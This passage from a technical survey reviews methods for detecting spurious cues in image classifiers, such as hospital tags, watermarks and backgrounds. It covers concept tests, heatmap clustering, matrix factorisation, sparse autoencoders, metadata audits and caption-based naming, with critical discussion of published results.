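The second network's AUROC was 0.81 on test images with the same bias, so a hospital that tested it on similar data would have thought it the better of the two. The problem is much clearer from the sentences, but even the ordinary network had 13 about devices in its top 50. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons: the network may use devices, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. An auditor with only one network would have to judge whether 13 is high without a second network for comparison.

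TextCAVs took third place in a 2024 competition to find planted triggers in ImageNet networks, and it helped its makers identify all four secret triggers. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that they had to remove concepts they expected to be unrelated to the trigger, and it shows phrases ranked by the difference in sensitivity between the tampered network and a clean one. The engineer has no clean copy of her network to compare against, so phrases for similar objects can outrank a cue. For an ordinary network's "orangutan" class, the top phrases were nearly all names of apes and monkeys.

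Text also limits which cues the method can test. Radiologists write about tubes because tubes matter to patients. They have little reason to mention the hospital's tag or the image noise from its scanner, so a list taken from their reports would probably contain neither. If CLIP doesn't represent a cue well, no phrase for it will produce a good vector.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In these experiments, the researchers already knew which cues to look for. Adebayo and colleagues compared this with the engineer's situation, in which nobody has mentioned the tag. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a cue in one class of each dataset: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a vertical striped pattern, or a blurred background. They then used the spurious score's cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1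 to separate "spurious" networks from "normal" ones.

They tested four kinds of heatmap, TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by how much each affects the network's error on a test image. They compared the explanations using three measures.

- *Known spurious signal detection* asks whether a spurious network's explanation of an image with the cue matches the correct explanation, which points only to the cue.
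- *Cause for concern* compares a spurious and a normal network on images without the cue. If their explanations are alike, an auditor who never happens to look at a tagged image gets no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two networks on images with the cue. If their explanations are alike, a normal network can look as if it uses the cue.

For heatmaps, the measures use a visual similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four kinds of heatmap and three data sets.

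| Measure | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

So heatmaps could show a known tag but not a known blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between these networks' heatmaps and a map that marks only the tag was 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer who saw such a heatmap could wrongly reject the network.

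The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For three of the four kinds of heatmap, the tag figures lie between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps of spurious and normal networks differed on clean images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. That seems right, because the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with, and a map doesn't show a tag that isn't in the picture, even if it differs from another network's map.

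TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when they were among the tested concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It had trouble detecting the blur even when it was on the list. When the list contained only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious networks' concept scores from the normal ones. The engineer must also test each cue against the right class, which means five tests per cue if there are five grades of arthritis.

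A common sign of a good ranking of training images is that the top images belong to the same class as the test image. This measure misleadingly improved in networks that relied on a planted cue, because the cue appeared in only one class. To see why, the engineer would have to choose a tagged X-ray as the test image and notice the tags on the top images.

### Two hundred people with explanations

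Adebayo and colleagues then showed 200 people explanations of the dog classifiers. About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before, and some learned in advance which kinds of spurious cue might be present. All the participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
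|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led participants to reject the networks that relied on spurious cues unless they were told about the cues. Even then, only participants using TCAV rejected those networks, and only when the cues were visible.

The medians are slightly more favorable to explanations than that summary. Among people who weren't told, those with heatmaps or TCAV rated spurious networks one point lower than normal ones, while those without explanations rated both at 4. The explanations may have made people hesitate. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so that rating gives a hospital little help in deciding whether to install a network. The case for TCAV also rests on a difference of one point, between 3 and 2.

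### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that Adebayo's measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't be used to compare heatmaps with concepts. They replace the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced them. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing gives 50%.

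The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The concept method here extracts concept labels from the activations and is not TCAV.

| Images | Cue | Heatmaps | Ranked training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| | Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
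| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| | Stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| | Noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

Every kind of explanation contained some information about the cue. On 3dshapes, the network could be identified from its heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used. Concepts did worst in five of the six rows, partly because a short list of concept labels can hold less information than a heatmap.

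This reply doesn't contradict the study with 200 people, because they had to notice the cue for themselves. The engineer can't use the classifier as a tool yet. It learned from 140 networks with known answers for one particular cue, so whoever builds it must already have that cue in mind. It might also have learned to recognise other traces of training on altered images instead of reliance on the cue. A more useful test would train the classifier on some cues and try it on others, using photographs instead of coloured shapes.

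### Suspects from people

The value of all these tests depends on the list. Specialists can supply one, but they tend to list what should matter. Kim and colleagues tested the signs that doctors use on a network that graded eye disease from retinal photographs. The network was sensitive to one sign of moderate disease when grading mild disease, which fitted its tendency to rate mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the network to give that sign less weight. The finding is useful, but a list of medical signs could not have exposed a spurious cue such as a tag.

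People who know how a data set was made can add other cues to the list. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which specialised in cancer. The cancer clinic's images often included a ruler, because doctors use rulers to track the growth of tumours, and the clinics' cameras differed in quality. A network could learn to associate rulers and a type of camera with cancer. Someone who had worked in the cancer clinic might think of the ruler at once, but hardly anyone would think of a sensor that responds slightly too early, like the one in the photoacoustic machines.

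### Suspects from metadata

Most medical images come with records of attributes such as the patient's age and the year the image was taken. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, the tool in the newspaper's report, which comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT is designed to rank these attributes as possible shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. It measures two things for each attribute A.

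- *Utility* is how much A reveals about the class Y. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), the drop in uncertainty about the class once A is known, with an adjustment for chance.
- *Detectability* is how well a network can work out A from the image. G-AUDIT trains a network to predict A and measures the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

A classifier can use a cue such as the year as a shortcut only if the cue is linked to the label and the image reveals it. When the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each class. Otherwise a network could guess a cue such as the patient's age just by recognising the disease.

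The team applied the method to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes with the highest risk have nothing to do with the patient. Image height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. They were easy to detect even though the researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions, so the images must have kept other traces of their origin.

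Even a utility of 0.05 is large enough to matter. If a yes-or-no attribute and the class are both evenly split, and they match in 63% of images, their mutual information is about 0.05 bits. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues planted a fully visible mark, varied its utility, and tested classifiers on images where the link between mark and class was reversed. At the utility of the riskiest real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and a link seldom reverses completely.

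Metadata can expose cues that people can barely see. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably found nearly imperceptible marks that the researchers had planted in medical images. But the method can test only attributes that someone recorded. The ISIC audit has no column for rulers, so it could not have ranked them, however often they appeared beside tumours. G-AUDIT also examines the data rather than a finished classifier, and a classifier may be able to detect the year without using it for the diagnosis. A doctor still has to judge the results, because an attribute with high utility and detectability, such as age, can be a legitimate part of a diagnosis.

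### Suspects from language models

A person who downloads a classifier may have neither its training data nor a specialist to ask. Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues, in *Classifier-to-Bias*, start from a description of the task and the names of the classes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes for each class and several values for each attribute. For "birdhouse", it proposes shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. It then writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse", and a search finds 20 matching images, either with Bing or with CLIP in a collection of 12 million web pictures. The classifier's accuracy on these images gives a bias score for each value:

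score = accuracy for this value − average accuracy for the attribute's other values.

If a classifier were 90% accurate on rectangular birdhouses, 75% on cylindrical ones and 60% on spherical ones, the scores would be +0.225, 0 and −0.225. One of the vision transformers tested did in fact do better on rectangular birdhouses and worse on spherical ones.

To check the method, the researchers used two data sets in which people had labelled other attributes of the images. They counted a bias as real if it changed accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. The comparison method, Bias-to-Text, needs labelled images and takes keywords from the captions of images the classifier misclassifies.

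| Classifier and data | Method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes, CelebA | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, web collection | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-X | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, web collection | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |
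| | Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

Classifier-to-Bias found two to five times as many of the known biases without any labelled images, but it missed about four in five. Some of these misses may come from the check, which matches attribute names by how similar their wording is. More seriously, when the method found a known bias on ImageNet-X, it was wrong about as often as right on whether the attribute helped or hurt the classifier. Small samples may be part of the reason, because with 20 images per value, one extra mistake changes accuracy by 5 points, which is enough to count as a bias. Guimard and colleagues point to errors in the image search. If the search returns a lamp for "spherical birdhouse", the error is counted against the classifier.

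The proposed attributes are therefore more useful than the scores. An auditor could test each one on better images. Like LAD's phrases, the attributes will probably not include cues that come from how the images were collected, because this language model gets no images either.

SpurLens, from *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to vision-language models. GPT-4 proposes objects that might appear with a class, and an object detector that accepts any text description finds the images that contain them. Comparing a model's answers on images with and without each object shows which objects affect those answers. The models recognised things less accurately when the associated object was absent. Its presence could also make a model report something that wasn't there, in some cases more than ten times as often. The detector removes some of the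 guesswork of an image search, since it checks what is in each picture. But it can only check for things it can locate, such as a ruler or a bird feeder, and not for a blurred background or scanner noise, even if they are on the list.

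## Searching the classifier for cues nobody listed

The engineer can test only the cues she thinks of. To find others, she can look for patterns in the classifier's heatmaps or activations. This search doesn't require a predefined list of concepts, but the patterns it finds are unlabeled.

### Clustering heatmaps and image segments

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to the horse pictures, first sorts the heatmaps into groups.

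1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class. The version used here passes the class score backwards through the network, and each unit hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixel values therefore add up to the score.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
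4. Check the clustering's eigenvalues for a large jump from one to the next, a sign of well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two groups showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The pictures with the tag probably formed two groups because the tag ends up in a different place in each format.

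Using SpRAy, the team also found an unexpected cue in a second classifier, a deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. It recognised aeroplanes partly by this padding, which was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this earlier when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

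*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger collections by plotting each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, so that a person can see the groups. But heatmaps show only location, so two cues in the same place can fall into one group, and scanner noise may not form a group.

ACE clusters pieces of images instead. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, took 50 images of a class and cut each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. They enlarged every segment to full size, ran it through the network and clustered segments with similar activations. They then dropped outliers and ranked the clusters by their TCAV scores.

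For "basketball", the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. The clusters were easy to recognise. People shown six images picked the odd one out correctly 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Naming the clusters was harder, and on average only 56% of people described a cluster with the most common word for it or a synonym.

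Dropping outliers makes the clusters more coherent, but it can also discard a rare cue. A tag on 2% of the horse pictures would appear in about one of the 50 images, and ACE would probably remove it as noise, whereas a tag on a fifth of them would appear in about ten, perhaps enough to form a cluster.

### What CRAFT and FACE add to matrix factorisation

CRAFT and FACE both use matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of a few non-negative factors. CRAFT applies it to image crops. Fel and colleagues choose the images by the classifier's answer instead of the correct label, because an auditor who looks only at correct answers may miss the cues behind the mistakes.

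Near the final layer, a network tends to merge the different features of a class, since at that point it only has to separate the classes. A factor from that layer may therefore mix several features. CRAFT handles this recursively, taking the 10% of crops in which an unclear factor is strongest and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. When people saw a crop and had to choose between the original concept and the narrower one from the earlier layer, they chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

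CRAFT also has its own measure of importance, the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the class score Y varies. The index for concept i is the share of this variation that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were held fixed:

S_i = E[ Var(Y | all concepts except i) ] / Var(Y).

If the score is a plain sum of contributions k₁, k₂ and so on, the index for each contribution is k_i² divided by the sum of all the squares. For example, if a watermark contributes 3 and box edges contribute 1, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index depends on the size of each effect, while the TCAV score depends only on the signs of effects.

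Fel and colleagues tested whether the results help people spot a biased classifier. Participants studied a husky-or-wolf classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers on new images. Averaged over three sessions, they were right 62% of the time without explanations, 71% with ACE, 82% with the best heatmaps and 94% with CRAFT. The concepts were shown as example crops, without names. But on a harder task with two kinds of fox, people with CRAFT were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% without explanations.

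FACE changes what the factorisation aims for. Ordinary factorisation tries only to rebuild the activations A from the factors UWᵀ. Bhusal and colleagues add a second term for the classifier's predictions h:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) ).

The KL divergence is 0 when the original and rebuilt activations give the same class probabilities, and it grows as they differ. The constant λ sets the weight of this second term. By a standard inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a total difference of at most 0.2.

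In all the classes tested, images that the network had classified correctly were still classified correctly from the rebuilt activations. The ranking of concepts can also change, as it did for rabbits, where CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur of the body. But matching predictions doesn't guarantee that each factor holds a single cue. If a watermark and a cardboard box occur together, one factor that combines them predicts "carton" as well as two separate factors would.

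### Sparse autoencoders

A factorisation usually gives each class ten or twenty factors. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features at once, for all classes together, so a rare cue has a better chance of getting one to itself. It is a small network that turns activations x into a long list of features z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = φ(Ex), x̂ = Dz.

Training adjusts the tables E and D to bring x̂ close to x, while the function φ or an added penalty keeps most features at 0. A person works out what a feature stands for by looking at the images or patches that activate it most.

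Some evidence suggests that the features sparse autoencoders find match things people recognise. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these features matched labelled parts of scenes better than three older methods did, including a form of matrix factorisation, on almost every measure. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an aircraft classifier. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft, but others responded to a mixture of things, and the features showed only roughly where in the image something was.

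*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features in earlier layers feed those in later ones, and applies this method to seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues. For each class, the researchers took one image that contained the cue and found a feature for the cue among the most influential ones. Switching off that single feature reduced the network's dependence on the cue almost as well as SpuFix, an existing repair method. This shows that the features can represent spurious cues, but not that an auditor would have found them, because the researchers knew what to look for and picked images that contained it.

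### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to remove that need for prior knowledge. Their method needs a vision transformer and images of the class to be audited. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on all layers together. The transcoder computes features from the input to a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each patch separately. These features help rebuild the outputs of that block and later ones.

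The weights of a trained transcoder are the same for every image. One can therefore calculate how strongly any feature s feeds a later feature t without running any images:

w(s→t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes to the layers in between) · (the vector that t reads).

Unrelated features that are rarely active together can also have large weights between them. The method therefore multiplies each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. The resulting map of which concepts feed into which is called a concept circuit.

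To check that the map reflects the network, Chen and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes and set the ten concepts with the largest weights to their average values.

| Accuracy | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Without 10 random concepts | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Without the top 10 by weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Without the top 10 by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
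| Without the top 10 by both combined | 22% | 62% | 44% |

DINO is a model trained on images without labels. In all three models, the combined measure picked out the concepts that mattered most.

The search for spurious cues starts from the feature with the most influence on a class score. Chen and colleagues then sort the concepts that feed it by their weight and by how often they are active in images of the class. They took these images from three collections to avoid the quirks of any one. They treat a concept as causal if it has a high weight and is often active. A concept that is often active but has a low weight is shared with other classes. They flag a concept as spurious if it has a high weight but rarely appears with the class.

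The flagged concept was graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both match cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet by looking through thousands of candidates.

These are the only two classes shown, and there is no count of false alarms or missed cues. The rule also assumes that spurious cues are rare in the images used for the check. Jerseys appear in nearly all basketball pictures, so the rule would pass a classifier that relied on them and list "jersey" as a causal concept. False alarms are likely too, because unrelated features can also produce a high weight between concepts that are rarely active together. A person has to look at the top images for each flagged concept, say what they show and decide whether the concept belongs to the class. The transcoder reflects attention only indirectly, so a shortcut that depends on attention may not show up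 clearly.

The method's best-known result is on Waterbirds, where switching off background concepts raised a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% and 56% for two sparse autoencoders. However, the researchers chose those concepts by comparing circuits for images with water behind the bird with circuits for images with land behind it. This required knowing beforehand that the background was the cue, so the result provides little evidence that the method can find an unknown one.

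### Gradient probes

A classifier's mistakes can reveal its shortcuts. Suppose it labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The bird is in full view, so the error is probably due to the lack of water in the picture. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Computing the score requires the trained classifier and a set of images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or any other cue.

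1. For each class, crop patches from the images that the classifier assigned to it, and factorise their activations into concepts, as CRAFT does.
2. Collect the false negatives (images of the class that the classifier missed) and the false positives (other images that it assigned to the class).
3. For each of these, compute how the activations a would have to change to make the right answer more likely, and take one step in that direction: a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the classifier's error and d the size of the step.
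4. Work out which concepts are active before and after the step.

A concept's bias score is the average of two rates. The first is how often the step switches the concept on in false negatives, minus how often it switches it off. The second is how often the step switches the concept off in false positives, minus how often it switches it on. With invented numbers, suppose the step switches "open water" on in 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and off in 6 of 10 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, and never does the opposite in either group. The score is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept that scores above 0.55.

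On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation or open water. Their activity had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the average correlation with gender was only 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others. Cues to gender are spread over the hair, lips and eyes, and a method that works on small patches can't easily combine them.

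The researchers also removed the flagged concepts from the activations and measured worst-group accuracy. The extended version of *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* adds results on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own colour in training.

| Classifier | Unchanged | Flagged concepts removed | Same number of random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
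| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Digits, colour linked to digit | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Digits, no link in training | 88.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the flagged concepts matter to the shortcut. On CelebA, the results of random removals varied so much (±17.9 points) that the comparison is weak. On the digits, removing the concepts made the results worse, probably because they held information about shape as well as colour.

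The network in the last row had no colour shortcut to learn, yet the method still raised one or two false alarms on average. None of these concepts scored above 0.7, so a stricter limit would have excluded them, but an auditor wouldn't know that in advance. The method also failed to flag a concept for the nines in any run, although they were usually grey. Vitry and colleagues think the network treated grey as the default and hardly represented it. If so, the method could also miss cues that consist of something being absent, such as a missing tag on an X-ray.

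The method also needs the classifier to make enough mistakes. If every arthritis X-ray in the audit set has the tag and no other X-ray does, the classifier may make almost none. An auditor still has to judge whether each flagged concept is a spurious cue. For "blond", one flagged concept showed blond hair, which the classifier should use. The researchers suspect that the concept stood for long hair, a cue to gender, but this is their interpretation of the example patches.

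### Removing one patch at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) tests image patches, or tokens, without using concepts. The method drops each of an image's 196 patches in turn. A patch's influence is the model's confidence in the correct class with all patches, minus its confidence without that one. A vision transformer can still run with patches missing, so the method doesn't need to cover part of the image with something the network may react to.

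The method also needs a box drawn around the object. Its main score is the largest influence outside the box divided by the largest inside. If removing a watermark lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, and removing the most important patch of the object lowers it to 0.80, the score is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

Kang and colleagues used about 39,000 ImageNet validation images to score three transformers that had the same design but were trained differently. They left out images whose box filled nearly the whole picture. On images that all three models classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for a third model trained to fill in missing patches. On images that at least one model got wrong, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, respectively. Some of the high scores came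 from watermarks. On mammograms, high scores identified images in which a network had used tissue outside the breast.

A high score often has a harmless cause. After reviewing several hundred images, the researchers identified four common ones: a badly drawn box, a second object such as a player beside a ball, a very small object, and classes that look almost the same. "Space bar" had one of the highest average scores, up to 4.99, but the pictures show whole keyboards and the box marks one key. Small objects also raise the score because the method compares the largest of a few values inside the box with the largest of well over a hundred outside, so even random variation would tend to make the outside maximum larger.

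Low scores can also mislead. The carton watermark runs across the box, so its patches would count as part of the object. Scanner noise affects every patch, so dropping one patch leaves the noise in the others. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the scores against images with known spurious cues.

### Mixed factors and constant cues

A person has to interpret the results of each of these searches, and they can be ambiguous. On Waterbirds, one flagged concept looked like autumn leaves, but its top patches sometimes included a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern. Another looked like a coastline but often showed the edge between a bird and the sea. An auditor who labeled these concepts "leaves" and "coast" and had them removed would also remove some features of the bird.

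The number of factors is also a choice. In the digit experiments, the factorisation on average produced a concept that matched the colour well at every setting tried. The match was weaker with few concepts, and adding many more improved it little, perhaps because colour was then spread over several of them. Chen and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. A larger transcoder with more active features reproduced the network's computation better, but its features were harder to interpret. They settled on 6,144 features. Vitry and colleagues chose their settings for digits and Waterbirds by checking which ones recovered the known cue, which isn't possible when auditing for an unknown one.

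The hardest case is a cue that appears in every image of a class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect. Suppose the activations for each arthritis X-ray i are u_i(j + t), where j is the direction for a damaged joint, t is the direction for the tag, and u_i is a number that varies from image to image. A single factor, j + t, then reconstructs all the activations exactly. The auditor gets one concept that looks like "arthritis" and can't tell from the activations that it combines the joint and the tag.

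Cutting up the images can separate the tag from the joint, because a crop of the corner contains only the tag. This is a good reason to use crops or segments, as ACE, CRAFT and the gradient probes do. Cropping doesn't help with a watermark printed across the object or with scanner noise, which is in every crop. For those, the engineer needs other images, such as arthritis X-rays from a hospital with different machines.

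## Giving the cue a name from images and captions

Patterns found by searching the classifier still need names. A language model given only the class name is unlikely to propose a hospital tag, so several methods take their words from the images or from the classifier itself. Nearly all of these methods depend on captions at some point, and those that do can't name a cue that no caption mentions.

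### Keywords from misclassified images

Kim, Mo and colleagues describe Bias-to-Text (B2T) in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The method starts from the classifier's mistakes and has three steps for each class.

1. Collect the validation images of the class that the classifier got wrong, and run a captioner on them.
2. Extract the words that recur in the captions.
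3. Score each word a by how much better it matches the wrong images than the correct ones:

   score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images).

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's representation of the word and its representations of the images. Suppose, as an invented example, that "forest" has similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 to two waterbirds that the classifier missed, and 0.24 and 0.22 to two that it recognised. Its score is 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03. "Bird" fits all four images about equally well, so it scores close to 0 even if it appears in every caption.

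The table gives the published scores for the waterbird class. The middle column is the chance that a random waterbird the classifier recognised matches the word better than a random one it missed.

| Keyword | Chance that the recognised bird matches better | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bamboo | 29% | 2.85 |
| forest | 25% | 2.27 |
| woods | 26% | 2.24 |
| species | 54% | −0.09 |
| bird | 50% | −0.17 |

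A difference between two cosines can't exceed 2, so these scores must be on another scale, probably multiplied by 100. Across all the keywords, the two measures have a correlation of −0.95. Kim, Mo and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects how severe a bias is, but a strong correlation was almost guaranteed because both measures compare the same CLIP similarities for the same two sets of images.

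The score also doesn't depend on how many images the classifier got wrong. Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 89.9%, yet the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. The few waterbirds that the better classifier still missed were apparently also in forests. A high score indicates what the misclassified images have in common, and an auditor should count them separately.

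There is better evidence that the keywords are useful. Kim, Mo and colleagues put them into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", used CLIP to assign each training image to the closest prompt, and used the resulting groups for robust training. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% for blond hair on CelebA. Training with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%, so the keywords worked as well as those labels on these two datasets.

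The keywords for a class describe the images of that class that the classifier gets wrong, so they often name the opposite of the cue. A classifier that relies on water misses waterbirds in bamboo, and one that associates blond hair with women misses blond men. The arthritis X-rays that the engineer's network misses are those without a tag, and a captioner is unlikely to write "no hospital tag". She would do better to look at the keywords for the healthy knees that the network labels "arthritis", because those X-rays show the tag.

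On larger image collections, B2T found cues that nobody had planted. CLIP often labelled ImageNet's ants as bees when the picture included a flower, and stethoscopes as pacifiers when it included a baby. An ImageNet classifier tested on household photographs from many countries often misclassified wardrobes whose captions mentioned a "cave", apparently because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms. Other keywords exposed faulty labels. For example, "bee" came up as a keyword for misclassified flies because some of the images labelled as flies showed bees.

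Although the method found these cues, it missed more than 90% of the known biases on both datasets in the comparison by Guimard and colleagues.

Single words can also be hard to interpret. LADDER, another method that starts from errors, collects sentences that fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones, so they describe what the misclassified images lack. A language model then uses these sentences to form hypotheses about which slices fail and why. Each hypothesis can be tested on images that match it and images that don't. Unlike a keyword, a hypothesis can combine several clues, but only ones that appear in the sentences.

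### Names from the classifier's weights

B2T captions the validation images that a classifier gets wrong, so it can't name a shortcut if no image in the validation set exposes it. Even a large validation set may contain few mistakes per class. ImageNet's has 50 images per class, so a classifier with 76% accuracy makes about 12 mistakes on an average class, and these can have many different causes.

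*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at the classifier's weights. Its method, BEE, trains a final layer on top of the CLIP encoder. Because CLIP places images and texts in one space, the weights for each class can start as CLIP's representation of the class name. During training they move towards features of the class, but also towards other things that are common in its pictures.

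To name those other things, BEE runs a captioner on the training images and extracts short phrases. A language model and a dictionary of word relations, WordNet, remove words that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining phrase c gets a score for each class k,

score(k, c) = w_k · c − min_j (w_j · c),

where w_k is the final list of weights for class k, and the minimum is taken over all classes j. A phrase scores high if it is close to the weights of one class and far from those of at least one other.

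BEE is based on the idea that weights drift from their starting point during training, but this formula uses only the final weights. "Firemen" may therefore score high for "fire truck" partly because the two phrases were already close in CLIP's space before training. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing between what CLIP already contained and what a classifier learned from the new data is an open problem.

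To check three of the phrases found on ImageNet, the researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with the suspected cue.

| Animal | Added cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Most relevant wrong answer, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
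| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The peafowl result is striking because the classifier predicted the class that BEE had linked to firemen, even though the pictures contain no fire truck. B2T could have found this cue only if the validation set included something like a peafowl among firemen. The other two results are less clear. In the newspaper pictures, the dog is also in a man's lap, where it takes up less of the image. With shrimp and pasta, about 52% of the pictures got neither the right label nor "American lobster", which means that much of the drop has another cause.

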